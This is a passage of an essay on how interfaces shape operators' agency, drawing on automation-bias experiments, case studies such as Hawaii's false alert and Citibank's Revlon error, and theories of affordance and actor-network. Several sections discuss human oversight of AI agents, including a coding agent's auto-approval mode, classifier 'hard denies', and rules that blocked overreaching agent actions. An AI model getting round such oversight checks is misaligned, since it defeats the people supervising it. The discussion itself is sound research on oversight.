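Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Researchers usually measure it by mixing wrong advice with right advice and seeing how often people follow the wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures do not predict error rates in a hospital, because the product did not exist and almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

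*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect support made participants less accurate than they were without it. Hiding the advice would therefore also remove the benefit of correct advice.

These experiments change the content of the advice, which depends on the software behind the interface. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested whether the same advice has a different effect when its form changes. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more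 often for African-American or Muslim men. When the advice was instead a flag that described the case without recommending an action, their choices remained unbiased.

Changing the wording thus removed the biased model's influence, even though the model was as biased as before. For the benefits office, this suggests that displaying "frequent changes of address" might do less harm than displaying "high risk: refuse", even if the same calculation produced both.

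### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they see advice or accept it. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before acting on a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice, and much of the later research builds on that paper's experiment.

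In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with a confidence figure. In the three forcing designs, they had to click to see the suggestion, decide before it appeared, or wait 30 seconds for it.

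When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time. Forcing cut this to 48%, a modest effect size (d = 0.36), and raised correct identifications from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to the wrong advice.

Across all the questions, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, people did about equally well with and without forcing, and in both cases better than with no AI. Participants also tended to like and trust the designs less when those designs led to better answers on the questions the AI got wrong. On average, forcing was most helpful to people who already enjoyed effortful thinking.

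Later trials have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Giving some participants only part of the explanation for the AI's suggestion, and leaving them to work out the rest, reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions.

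Forcing people to question a plan has worked less well. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, one considered what would happen if a key step changed, one did both, and a control group did neither.

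Ghosh and colleagues found that people who answered the questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered the what-if questions, but no forcing design differed significantly from the control. They nevertheless write in the abstract that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". After adjusting for the task and the participants' traits, they also found that the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. These results make it hard to recommend adding the questions.

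In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students, over a third of them students, classify heart sounds with the help of an AI. Half, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer first. The other half classified each recording themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

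Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not improve the physicians' performance, even though it gave each of them an independent answer to compare with the AI's. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who saw its answer first overruled it 65% of the time, while those who had already decided overruled it only 52% of the time. The initial answers of the group that decided first had not become less accurate as the AI got worse, so some of these physicians had the right answer and gave it up.

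One possible reason is that the physicians had learnt at the start that the AI was 96% accurate in testing. As it got worse, the confidence of those who decided first fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues call this explanation tentative. Only 12.5% of participants reported, without being asked, that the system had become less reliable. This was a small laboratory experiment, and real systems seldom fail so quickly or completely. But it shows that operators can abandon their own judgement even when the interface gets them to form it independently.

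Operators can also infer from the layout what their job is. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve people with experience of marking student work checked an AI's grades. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Their task was to oversee the system, but all four groups were drawn into marking the answers themselves, which they found inefficient. One participant blamed the format of the answers for a return to "old habits of grading exams".

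When the groups designed their own screens, two groups left out the accept-or-reject choice for each test and kept only a button to finish. They thought asking for a verdict on every test would encourage people to mark every test. The workshops had no comparison group, so they cannot show how strong the format's effect was. Because the habits came from years of marking, the format could only trigger them in people who already had them.

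### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended "This is not a drill." State officials said at first that an employee had made the wrong selection during a routine test. A picture that did not show the real screen became a popular example of bad design. It showed a cluttered menu in which the drill and the real alert looked almost alike. The news site Honolulu Civil Beat reported within days that the picture was inaccurate.

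The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave a different account in its April 2018 report. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at a shift change by playing a recorded message over the telephone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the words "this is not a drill", taken from the script for a real attack. Others on the shift understood that it was a drill, but the officer at the alert terminal later wrote that the attack had seemed real. The officer chose the live alert and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt.

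If the officer's account is true, a tidier menu would not have prevented the alert, because the officer picked the correct item for a real attack. But the officer also had the most reason to offer an excuse. In January 2018, FCC investigators, who had not been able to interview the officer, said they could not fully judge the account, but noted that the officer had correctly remembered hearing "this is not a drill". The state's inquiry found that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. That history also fits the account, and it suggests problems with training and supervision.

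The software still had faults. It showed the same confirmation prompt before a test and before a live alert, so the prompt could not help an officer who was wrong about which one was needed. It also did not require a second person to agree, and a colleague who knew about the drill would probably have refused.

The agency also had no prepared message for withdrawing a false alert, so staff had to write one, and the correction went out 38 minutes after the warning. The FCC blamed the delay on poor planning as well as the software, since the agency had not expected to send a false alert and had no procedure for handling one.

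### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank, which was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. By mistake, it also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Some lenders refused to return their share, and Judge Jesse Furman explained how the mistake happened in his February 2021 judgment in the resulting lawsuit.

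Revlon wanted to settle with some of the lenders and leave the loan in place for the rest. In Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this was to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying every lender. The operator then had to divert the principal, the sum borrowed, to an internal "wash account" so that only the interest left the bank. This required setting three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund". The contractor who entered the payment set only "principal", and Flexcube sent the principal out as well.

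Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check it, and a senior manager to approve it. All three believed that putting the wash account in the "principal" field was enough to send the principal there. The manager checked that field, found the wash account, and replied that the principal was going where it should.

Having three people check a payment is valuable if they make different mistakes. If each person independently missed one error in ten, only one error in a thousand would get past all three. But if all three hold the same false belief about a field, the second and third will approve whatever the first approves, and the number of approvals is a poor measure of how safe the payment is.

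Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and a prompt to continue, but it did not show the amount. The warning therefore also fit the correct payment, which would have sent $7.8 million in interest out of the bank. Displaying the total would have distinguished the mistake from the correct payment.

Citibank's manual, however, required the operator to set all three fields. Someone who knew this could have made the payment correctly on the same screen. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2022, but the dispute was over whether the lenders could keep the money, so the account of the error still holds.

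### Shifting the odds and removing the option

In the experiments that changed the display or the controls, the clearest effects on harmful or mistaken decisions were between about 16 and 31 percentage points, which is large enough to matter to anyone who designs a benefits system. But several changes made no detectable difference, and a design meant to strengthen human judgement can fail to do so, as it did with Yan's rule-writers and with the physicians who had to decide first.

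No display led everyone to make the same choice. Even with a bare permission prompt, after which most people clicked "yes", 143 of Anthropic's testers clicked "no". The interfaces made some choices more likely without determining them, as the conditioning view would predict. A defender of the defining view can fairly object that the experiments could not have shown an interface taking a choice away, because both buttons always worked.

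Auto mode does take an option away. Anthropic's "hard denies" cover actions such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier should never approve these, even when the developer asks for them, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. Developers who want to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The "never" rules in Yan's study worked similarly, blocking 31 overreaching actions without prompting anyone, though the participants had removed the option themselves.

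The two accidents are mixed cases. Nothing on the screen forced Hawaii's officer to send the alert. The interface had no ready-made option for retracting it, which delayed the staff but did not stop them.

Citibank's software may have had no direct way to pay off some lenders while keeping the loan going for the others. The bank had found a workaround, which supports the conditioning view. But the workaround was safe only for people who knew what the "front" and "fund" fields did, so the lack of a direct option made a mistake more likely.

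## What does the claim that interfaces define agency leave out?

Citibank's loan software allowed the correct payment to Revlon's lenders, but three people in a row failed to make it. Critics of the view that interfaces define agency think that a list of the actions an interface allows leaves out too much. Some point to the operator's reasons and abilities, others to the institutions that keep a design in place or to the systems behind the screen.

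### Choosing among the options

If an interface sorts claims into three risk bands and has two buttons, "approve" and "refuse", a benefits officer can follow any of eight fixed rules for which button to press in each band. The interface doesn't determine which rule the officer follows. One officer may refuse every "high" claim while a colleague approves everybody. If human agency is the capacity to choose and act for reasons, a list of possible rules describes a person's options but not which one they will choose or why.

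Officers' reasons can matter even when their choices match. Suppose one officer refuses every claim the software rates "high" because the manager dislikes approvals. Another does the same after reviewing a year of closed cases and finding that most "high" claims were false. If the ratings became less reliable, only the officer who checks closed cases would have cause to stop.

This freedom can thwart the goals of whoever chose the software. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev et al., 2024) models arrangements such as a job centre, where a strategic decision-maker, perhaps a ministry, picks an algorithm to serve its goals. The algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chances of finding work and recommends what to offer, such as a training course, and a caseworker makes the final decision. If nothing constrains the caseworkers, they can follow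 any policy regardless of what the algorithm recommends, so the ministry has no control over which goals the job centre serves.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also prove that even if caseworkers may change only a small share of recommendations, a ministry can still pick the wrong algorithm if it ignores how they will use those changes.

Suppose a benefits office can buy software that makes 10 mistakes per 100 claims or software that makes 12, and it lets officers change five decisions per 100. The more accurate product's mistakes look plausible, so the officers correct one and spoil four correct decisions, which leaves 13 mistakes. The other product's mistakes are obvious, so the officers correct five and leave seven. If the office compared the products without accounting for the officers' changes, it would buy the wrong one. A cautious buyer could instead consider everything the officers might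 do with each product and choose the one with the better worst case.

A defender of the defining view can answer that "any policy" here means any policy over the treatments on offer. The operator chooses freely among options that someone else set, so a caseworker in the model cannot offer a course that the job centre does not run. The available information also limits the choice. The officer who checked old claims needed access to them, and an officer who sees only the band can base a decision only on that.

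That is a fair answer, but it narrows the defining view's claim. An interface can fix the set of options without fixing what operators do with them. The eight rules allow any refusal rate from zero to 100%, so they would be almost no help to an office trying to predict next month's refusals.

### The quarrel over Long Island's bridges

Critics also call the view that interfaces define agency technologically deterministic. Scholars of technology have debated a similar claim for decades, mostly through the example of Robert Moses's low bridges over the Long Island parkways.

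In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986, first published in 1980), Langdon Winner defended the idea that machines and structures can "embody specific forms of power and authority". The essay's most famous example is a set of about two hundred low road bridges on Long Island, near New York City, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who ran much of the region's public building from the 1920s, made them low on purpose to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who often relied on buses, would then have trouble reaching Jones Beach, the public park Moses built on the coast.

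If the story is true, the bridges resemble a screen with a missing button, since they rule out an action without anyone having to forbid it. But in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) argued that the story is contrary to fact. The rules already kept buses and other commercial traffic off the parkways, and buses could reach the beaches by other roads. Higher bridges would not have let more buses through. Joerges concluded that the power people see in built things depends on the laws, officials and owners that give those things their authority, not on their shape.

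If the benefits office adds a button marked "ask for documents" but keeps its rule of refusing any claim after fourteen days, the claimant may be no better off.

Steve Woolgar, who had studied how a computer company "configures" its users, wrote a reply to Joerges with Geoff Cooper. *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999) treated the bridge story as an urban legend and introduced a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. They did not think the timetable settled the matter, because people have to interpret timetables as well as bridges. Some readers thought they had neglected a researcher's duty to answer the question or keep quiet, while others thought they had usefully shown how rarely anyone finds conclusive evidence of what a designer meant. Joerges (1999) replied in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* that they had misread him, since he had not set out to disprove Winner's account.

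The dispute weakens the example more than it weakens Winner's general thesis. Bus timetables are not evidence of what Moses intended. A ban on buses suggests that the bridges had little effect of their own while it lasted, but a government can lift a ban quickly, whereas raising two hundred bridges takes years. Structures can therefore preserve a policy after its supporters have left. Software does this to a lesser degree, since adding a button takes more work than writing a memo but much less than raising a bridge.

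Winner also rejected simple determinism, and his essay includes an example that does not depend on anyone's motives. In the 1970s, disabled people in the United States pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements shut them out, mostly because of neglect. A flight of steps stops a wheelchair user even if they have a legal right to enter. Someone who thinks interfaces define agency can therefore drop the example of the bridges and rely on the steps instead. They also do not need to believe that technology drives history, only that an officer has to work with the current screen until the office changes it.

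But entrance steps that stop a wheelchair user do not stop most other people, so whether the steps prevent entry depends on the person.

### The same control for different people

The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" to describe this kind of dependence. The surface of a pond will hold up a water insect but not a person, so support depends on both the water and the animal. Andreasen's *Destituting the Interface* quotes Gibson's definition of the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. By this definition, an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it. Donald Norman, who brought the idea into design, therefore introduced a separate word, "signifier", for the cues that show people what they can do.

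In 2001, the sociologist Ian Hutchby used the concept of affordances to find a middle position between determinism and the view that a technology, like a text, is open to any interpretation. He argued that affordances frame what people can do with an object but do not determine it. The sociologist Jenny Davis later asked how objects afford actions, for whom and under what circumstances. An object can encourage, discourage or rule out an action, and its effect may differ from person to person. In her account, this depends largely on whether people perceive a function, have the physical and mental skill to use it, and are supported in using it by norms and institutions.

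The effect of a button marked "ask for documents" would vary between workers in the same office. An officer who remembers the old paper form would probably click the button at once. A temporary worker whose contract depends on clearing forty claims an hour might not use it, and a new recruit might not know what happens after clicking it.

*Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, by Ana Pop Stefanija and a co-author, reports such differences. For the study, 47 master's students each requested their personal data in 2020 from one of eight platforms, including Facebook, Spotify and Tinder. They also explored the platforms' own transparency tools and kept diaries. The students were users the platforms had profiled rather than operators, but they too depended on what an interface let them see and do.

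The students often received raw data, sometimes in JSON, a file format meant mainly for programs. Those with more technical skill could understand it, while others asked the researchers for help. All of them were taking a course on data and privacy, so people in general would probably have struggled more.

The students' diaries contained 159 requests for more agency, which the researchers sorted into the abilities to see, to understand and to act. For example, 68% of the students wanted to know how the platforms made automated decisions about them. The researchers call functions that would support these abilities "agency affordances". They argue that such functions need education and regulation as well as visible controls, because a control alone does not guarantee that anyone can use it.

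The same study provides the best reply to this objection. The platforms let users see some of the guesses made about them, but offered no way to reject or correct those guesses. An affordance may vary from user to user, but these actions were unavailable to everyone, including users whose technical skill made the files easier to read.

Torsten Andreasen also objects that affordance theory explains little about power. Gibson described what prey and predator afford each other as reciprocal, without indicating how unequal the relation is. Andreasen therefore contrasts thinking of technology as a medium, which affords certain uses because of how someone made it, with thinking of it as a *dispositif*, or apparatus, which determines and limits what people may do. *Dispositif* is Michel Foucault's term for an arrangement of institutions, rules and buildings that serves a strategic purpose.

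In Andreasen's view, the digital interface blurs the difference between a flaw in the medium and a use of power. When a button is missing, the officer can't tell from the screen whether the designers forgot it or the managers left it out to keep requests down. To tell which it was, the officer would need to know something about the office.

Andreasen's main example is *Intimate Transactions*, an art installation from 2005. Two people in different places move their bodies on sensor-fitted shelves to steer figures through a shared virtual world. Each can collect things from the world's creatures, but doing so makes the world slower and poorer until the two cooperate to give them back. The artists hoped the work would teach people to act ecologically. Andreasen sees it as a system that rewards taking part and punishes staying out, and concludes that the interface leaves "no way out".

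This comes close to the defining view, but an interpretation of one artwork is weak support for it. Visitors to the installation can step off the shelf and go home. The benefits officer may lose the job by walking away from the screen, but that constraint comes from the employment contract rather than the interface.

### Where the interface stops

Much of this argument treats the interface as a device that the operator uses directly. *De-centring the interface* (Lipp, Helm and colleagues, 2025) argues that research has focused too much on such devices, including screens and keyboards. It proposes studying interfacing, a process spread over many places and political from the start. This process includes links between bodies and machines, and between machines. An application programming interface (API), for instance, is a set of rules for how one program can request data or actions from another.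 Such links help whole sectors, including stock trading, to run automatically.

*Acts of interfacing in an entangled life* argues that screens are becoming simpler while the infrastructure beneath them becomes more complex and harder to understand. The paper therefore treats interfacing as a negotiation between people and large systems, rather than the older picture of a user controlling things represented on a screen.

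Suppose the benefits software gets each claimant's address history from a housing register. The API returns the number of moves in the past year, but not the reasons for them. If a claimant has moved four times to escape a violent partner, that reason is lost before any software calculates a risk band, and redesigning the office's screen would not recover it. Later in the process, the rule that refuses claims after fourteen days may be in a payments program that no officer ever sees.

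On this objection, defenders of the defining view attribute limits to the screen when those limits come from elsewhere. They could broaden the word "interface" to cover every link from the housing register to the bank, but their view would then be as uninformative as it is on Galloway's broad use of the word.

They would do better to keep the narrow meaning and say that the officer meets those limits at the screen. An officer who sees only "high" doesn't know the reason for the four moves, whatever happened to it. An engineer can use the wider unit to find the fault, and a manager can use the narrower one to work out what the officer could have known. Neither is wrong, but anyone who judges the officer by the wider unit will expect too much, because the officer can't see what an API failed to send.

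### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault in this kind of hidden link gave researchers an unusual opportunity. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to send for investigation. From August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the program also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

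The county later found that some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros. The displayed score was usually right or nearly right, but sometimes it differed a good deal from what the model should have produced. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores to see what workers had done when the tool was wrong. The displayed score also took account of the risk of another report, so two cases with the same high score could carry different labels. But cases with the same score and label looked alike in the tool, and the same approval rule applied to them. If workers had just followed the tool, they would have treated correct and incorrect scores alike.

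| What the screen showed | Share that workers sent for investigation |
| --- | --- |
| "Mandatory", all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory", by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers thus overrode 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, even though each override needed a supervisor. The 66% figure includes those mistakes, so the difference between correct and mistaken labels must have been larger than nine percentage points. Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When a score was too high, their decisions showed no clear sign that they had noticed, except among the highest scores.

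Investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers' judgement was sound. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons why workers could do this. The workers had heard the telephone call, they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history, and they had learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study used past cases, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also doesn't show who was right about any child, because a "mistaken" score is one that differed from the model's corrected prediction.

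The argument for the defining view assumes that operators have no other way to learn about a case, but these workers had at least two, the telephone call and the records system. A defender could reply that the records system is also an interface, so some workers may have only replaced one screen with another. The call, however, had nothing to do with the risk display. Without the call and the records, even a very experienced worker would have had little chance of spotting a false zero. Workers who joined after 2016 might also do worse, since they never learnt to manage without a score.

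The tool still had an effect. Cases that deserved a "mandatory" label were investigated 58% of the time before the county introduced the tool and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. As the conditioning view predicts, the score changed which families were investigated, and workers' own knowledge changed how far they followed the score.

Judges also differ in how they use the same tool, sometimes for bad reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which found that racial differences in detention grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The power to override lets judges act on prejudice as well as knowledge, and a description of the screen would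 not reveal either.

### Experience with the same tool

More recent field evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed how people used Claude Code, a coding agent that then asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%.

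More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is a more hopeful view of experience than the result of the experiment in which testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts went on.

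However, interruptions may have risen partly because automatic approval changes how users object, even if they are no more watchful. Someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt, but someone on automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that its default settings may explain some of the change and that experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who found the tool useful.

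An interruption also does not always mean that the user caught a mistake. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, 17% as responses to Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the figures do not measure how many of those turns should have been stopped.

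The figures show that people change their interface as they learn. New users face a series of prompts, which experienced users have often switched off. The interface a person ends up with therefore depends partly on what that person has learnt and prefers. This holds even if, as a defender of the view that interfaces define agency can say, the setting that turns off the prompts is itself a control Anthropic provided.

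Skill also affects what people get from the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task. By this measure, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python may be an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce.

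A session counted as a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved their aim and there was hard evidence for it, such as software passing its tests. Novices managed this in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or above in 28% to 33%. These rates adjust for the kind, value and subject of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

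Knowing the problem seemed to matter more than knowing how to program. Among sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers' success rate. Although novices and experts both typed their instructions into a text box, a typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve.

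These differences may be overstated. The ratings of expertise and the judgements of success came from the same transcripts, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert. The sessions also came from command-line, web and desktop versions, so not everyone had the same interface. Still, almost all of the difference would have to be an artefact for the strong form of the defining view to hold, because that view rules out one person regularly achieving what another cannot with the same controls.

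### What oversight needs besides a screen

If operators' results depend on more than the interface, then so does human oversight, the arrangements under which people monitor an automated system and can correct or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a framework for it that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They ask whether the people in charge of oversight are able to act, and break this down into several conditions. In the benefits office, the conditions would look like this:

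- Authority means that the officer has permission to overrule the software, and not just a button that sends the case to someone else.
- Skill means knowing enough about benefits law and claimants' lives to make a better decision than the software's.
- Willingness depends on whether the officer feels responsible for the result and can accept the risk of being wrong.
- Situation awareness is a correct understanding of what the software is doing in this case.
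- Coordination matters when several people share the job, so that each knows who is supposed to step in.

A good display contributes most to situation awareness. It can support the other conditions, for example by showing who is responsible for a case, but it cannot give an officer legal authority or knowledge of the law.

Officers may meet all these conditions and still be unable to intervene in practice. According to Gaube and colleagues, feasibility depends on how much effort intervening takes, how often it is necessary, the consequences of delay and what the organisation's policies permit. They also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting the software's output quickly. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two people had formal responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Redesigning either person's screen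 would not necessarily have prevented this.

Improving only the screen may help less than expected, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each of the five conditions holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others. All five then hold in about 59% of cases (0.9⁵). A display that guaranteed situation awareness would raise this to about 66% (0.9⁴). Real conditions are unlikely to be independent, since officers who know the law well may also be more willing to use it. Even so, an officer who lacks authority gains little from seeing the case more clearly.

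Allegheny's hotline met several of these conditions, since its workers had experience, access to the facts and a way to overrule the tool through a supervisor. We cannot tell from the framework which of these mattered most there. Gaube and colleagues built it from earlier research and discussions at a 2025 seminar, and they write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

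### Options that are absent for everyone

The claim that interfaces define agency is still partly right, because people cannot use a control that the interface does not have, whatever their skill, authority or willingness. The students who could read their data files had no more power to reject a platform's guesses than those who could not. The same probably applies to a developer who runs into one of auto mode's "hard denies".

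One way to test whether an interface has removed an option is to ask what the most skilled and best-placed operator could do by any available route. The missing button is an obstacle, perhaps a serious one, if a veteran benefits officer can still get the documents by telephoning the claimant. But if the officer has no telephone and the post room returns whatever arrives, the missing button removes the option for everyone at that desk.

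Whether an interface defines agency depends partly on the period considered. A student in the European Union who disputed a platform's guess could complain to a data protection authority, and a claimant can appeal against a refusal. These routes may eventually produce a correction, but it would come too late for a person who needs the money for this week's rent. An interface can therefore determine what an operator is able to do in an afternoon, even if the institution has other options over a year.

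## What does it mean to say that agency emerges from relations between people and machines?

In both the defining and conditioning views, the screen adds to or limits the operator's abilities. In the relational view, agency belongs to neither the person nor the machine alone. Defenders of this view draw mainly on science and technology studies, which examines how people produce knowledge and machines. Its main proponents agree that people do not bring a fixed stock of agency to a machine, but they disagree about what, if anything, exists before the person and the machine meet.

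### A person with a gun

The French sociologist Bruno Latour gives the best-known example in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), where he compares two American slogans. "Guns kill people" implies that a gun can turn a good citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association's answer, that people kill people, presents the gun as a neutral tool that only speeds up what a bad person would do anyway. Latour objects that both slogans imply that the person and the gun each have a fixed character before they come together.

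In Latour's version, an angry person wants to hurt somebody, lacks the strength, and picks up a gun. The person and the gun now form a third agent. If this agent pursues the person's original goal, the gun is just a tool, but if it does what guns are for, the gun's "script" has replaced the person's plan. Latour thinks the usual outcome is a new goal that belonged to neither, as when someone who only wanted to injure wants to kill once they are holding a gun.

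Latour says the one who acts in a shooting is "someone else (a citizen-gun, a gun-citizen)". Because few people would call a gun an agent, he uses the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that plays a part in an action. An actant can be larger or smaller than a person. An account of the shooting could put the gun lobby in place of the gun, or an unconscious motive in place of the gunman.

Latour's point that a gun can change its holder's goal proves less than he wants. If holding a gun makes an angry person want to kill, the wish is still the person's, and the gun is one of its causes. A defender of the conditioning view could agree with this.

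Latour's argument about flying is better. An aeroplane cannot carry passengers to São Paulo without airports, air-traffic controllers and ticket agents, so he says that airlines fly and Boeing 747s do not. He concludes that action is "a property of associated entities". Refusing a benefit claim because it is high-risk is similar, since neither the officer nor the software could do it alone.

Latour also explains how absent people can act through objects. Engineers who install a speed bump on a campus "delegate" to it the job of slowing cars. Drivers who would not slow down to protect students do so to protect their suspension, even when no engineer is watching. Similarly, if the benefits software refuses any claim that has waited fourteen days, the manager who chose that rule still affects claimants after retiring.

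### Resistance and accommodation

Latour, Michel Callon and John Law are leading figures in actor-network theory, which explains events by tracing the links between the people and things that produced them. The theory defines an actor broadly, as anything that makes a difference to the outcome. In the interview *Technology, agency, critique*, Aradau, Hoijtink and Leese (2019) discuss the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which a Finnish farmer cut while ploughing. The farmer, the plough and the cable all made a difference to relations between nuclear powers, presumably without the farmer intending it or the plough being able to intend anything.

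The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley doubted that sociologists could say anything useful about what things do. In *The Mangle of Practice*, Pickering (1993) describes their objection as a dilemma. Sociologists can study what scientists say about a machine, but those statements are human products. Or they can try to describe what the machine does, but scientists know more about that.

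Callon and Latour answered that they were treating agents like characters in a text, who can turn from people into things and back. Andrew Pickering thought that with this reply they gave up the most attractive part of their theory, its focus on devices that do things in the material world. He proposed that sociologists follow scientific work as it happens, because before a new machine exists, the scientists don't know what it will do either.

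Pickering's main example is the bubble chamber, a device for photographing the tracks of subatomic particles. In the early 1950s, the physicist Donald Glaser wanted to record more of the rare "strange" particles by using something denser than the vapour in existing detectors. He tried a range of liquids and solids, but at first none showed a track. Pickering calls each failure a "resistance", an obstacle to a goal, and each new attempt an "accommodation". In 1952 Glaser built small working prototypes in which bubbles formed along a particle's path through a superheated liquid.

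Glaser hoped to use the chamber to study cosmic rays, which arrive at unpredictable times. He wired it to a second detector that would trigger it when a particle passed, but the chamber produced no tracks. He tried other triggers, including the sound of the liquid starting to boil. Eventually he concluded that the tracks disappeared before the chamber could expand. He gave up on cosmic rays and took the chamber to a particle accelerator, where particles arrive on schedule, even though he had wanted to avoid "the factory environment of big machines".

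After changing the chamber to suit his goals, Glaser revised the goals to fit the chamber. Pickering calls this process the "mangle", after the old device for squeezing water out of washing. In his 1995 book, which Spinuzzi (2004) quotes, he also calls it a "dance of agency". But he distinguishes people from machines because people imagine things that do not exist yet and try to bring them about, and he sees no reason to think that televisions do. He knows that this breaks actor-network theory's rule of describing people and things in the same terms.

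Benefits officers might go through something similar. Suppose they notice that the software gives a "high" rating to people who move house often. They start typing the reasons for each move into a notes field, which the software takes into account. Then an update makes the software ignore the field, and the officers start telephoning claimants instead. After a year, both the officers' routine and the software have changed in ways nobody planned.

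Pickering's account fits less well if nobody updates the software for three years. He admits in a footnote that some machines, such as cars and televisions, do the same thing day after day, and he limits his claim to work that extends what scientists can build. When the software stays the same, only the officers adjust, and the conditioning view can explain that as people learning to use a tool.

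### Intra-action

Karen Barad, a theorist who draws on quantum physics, argues in *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003) that Pickering does not go far enough, because he still treats agency as a property of individual things, whether humans, weather systems or stereos.

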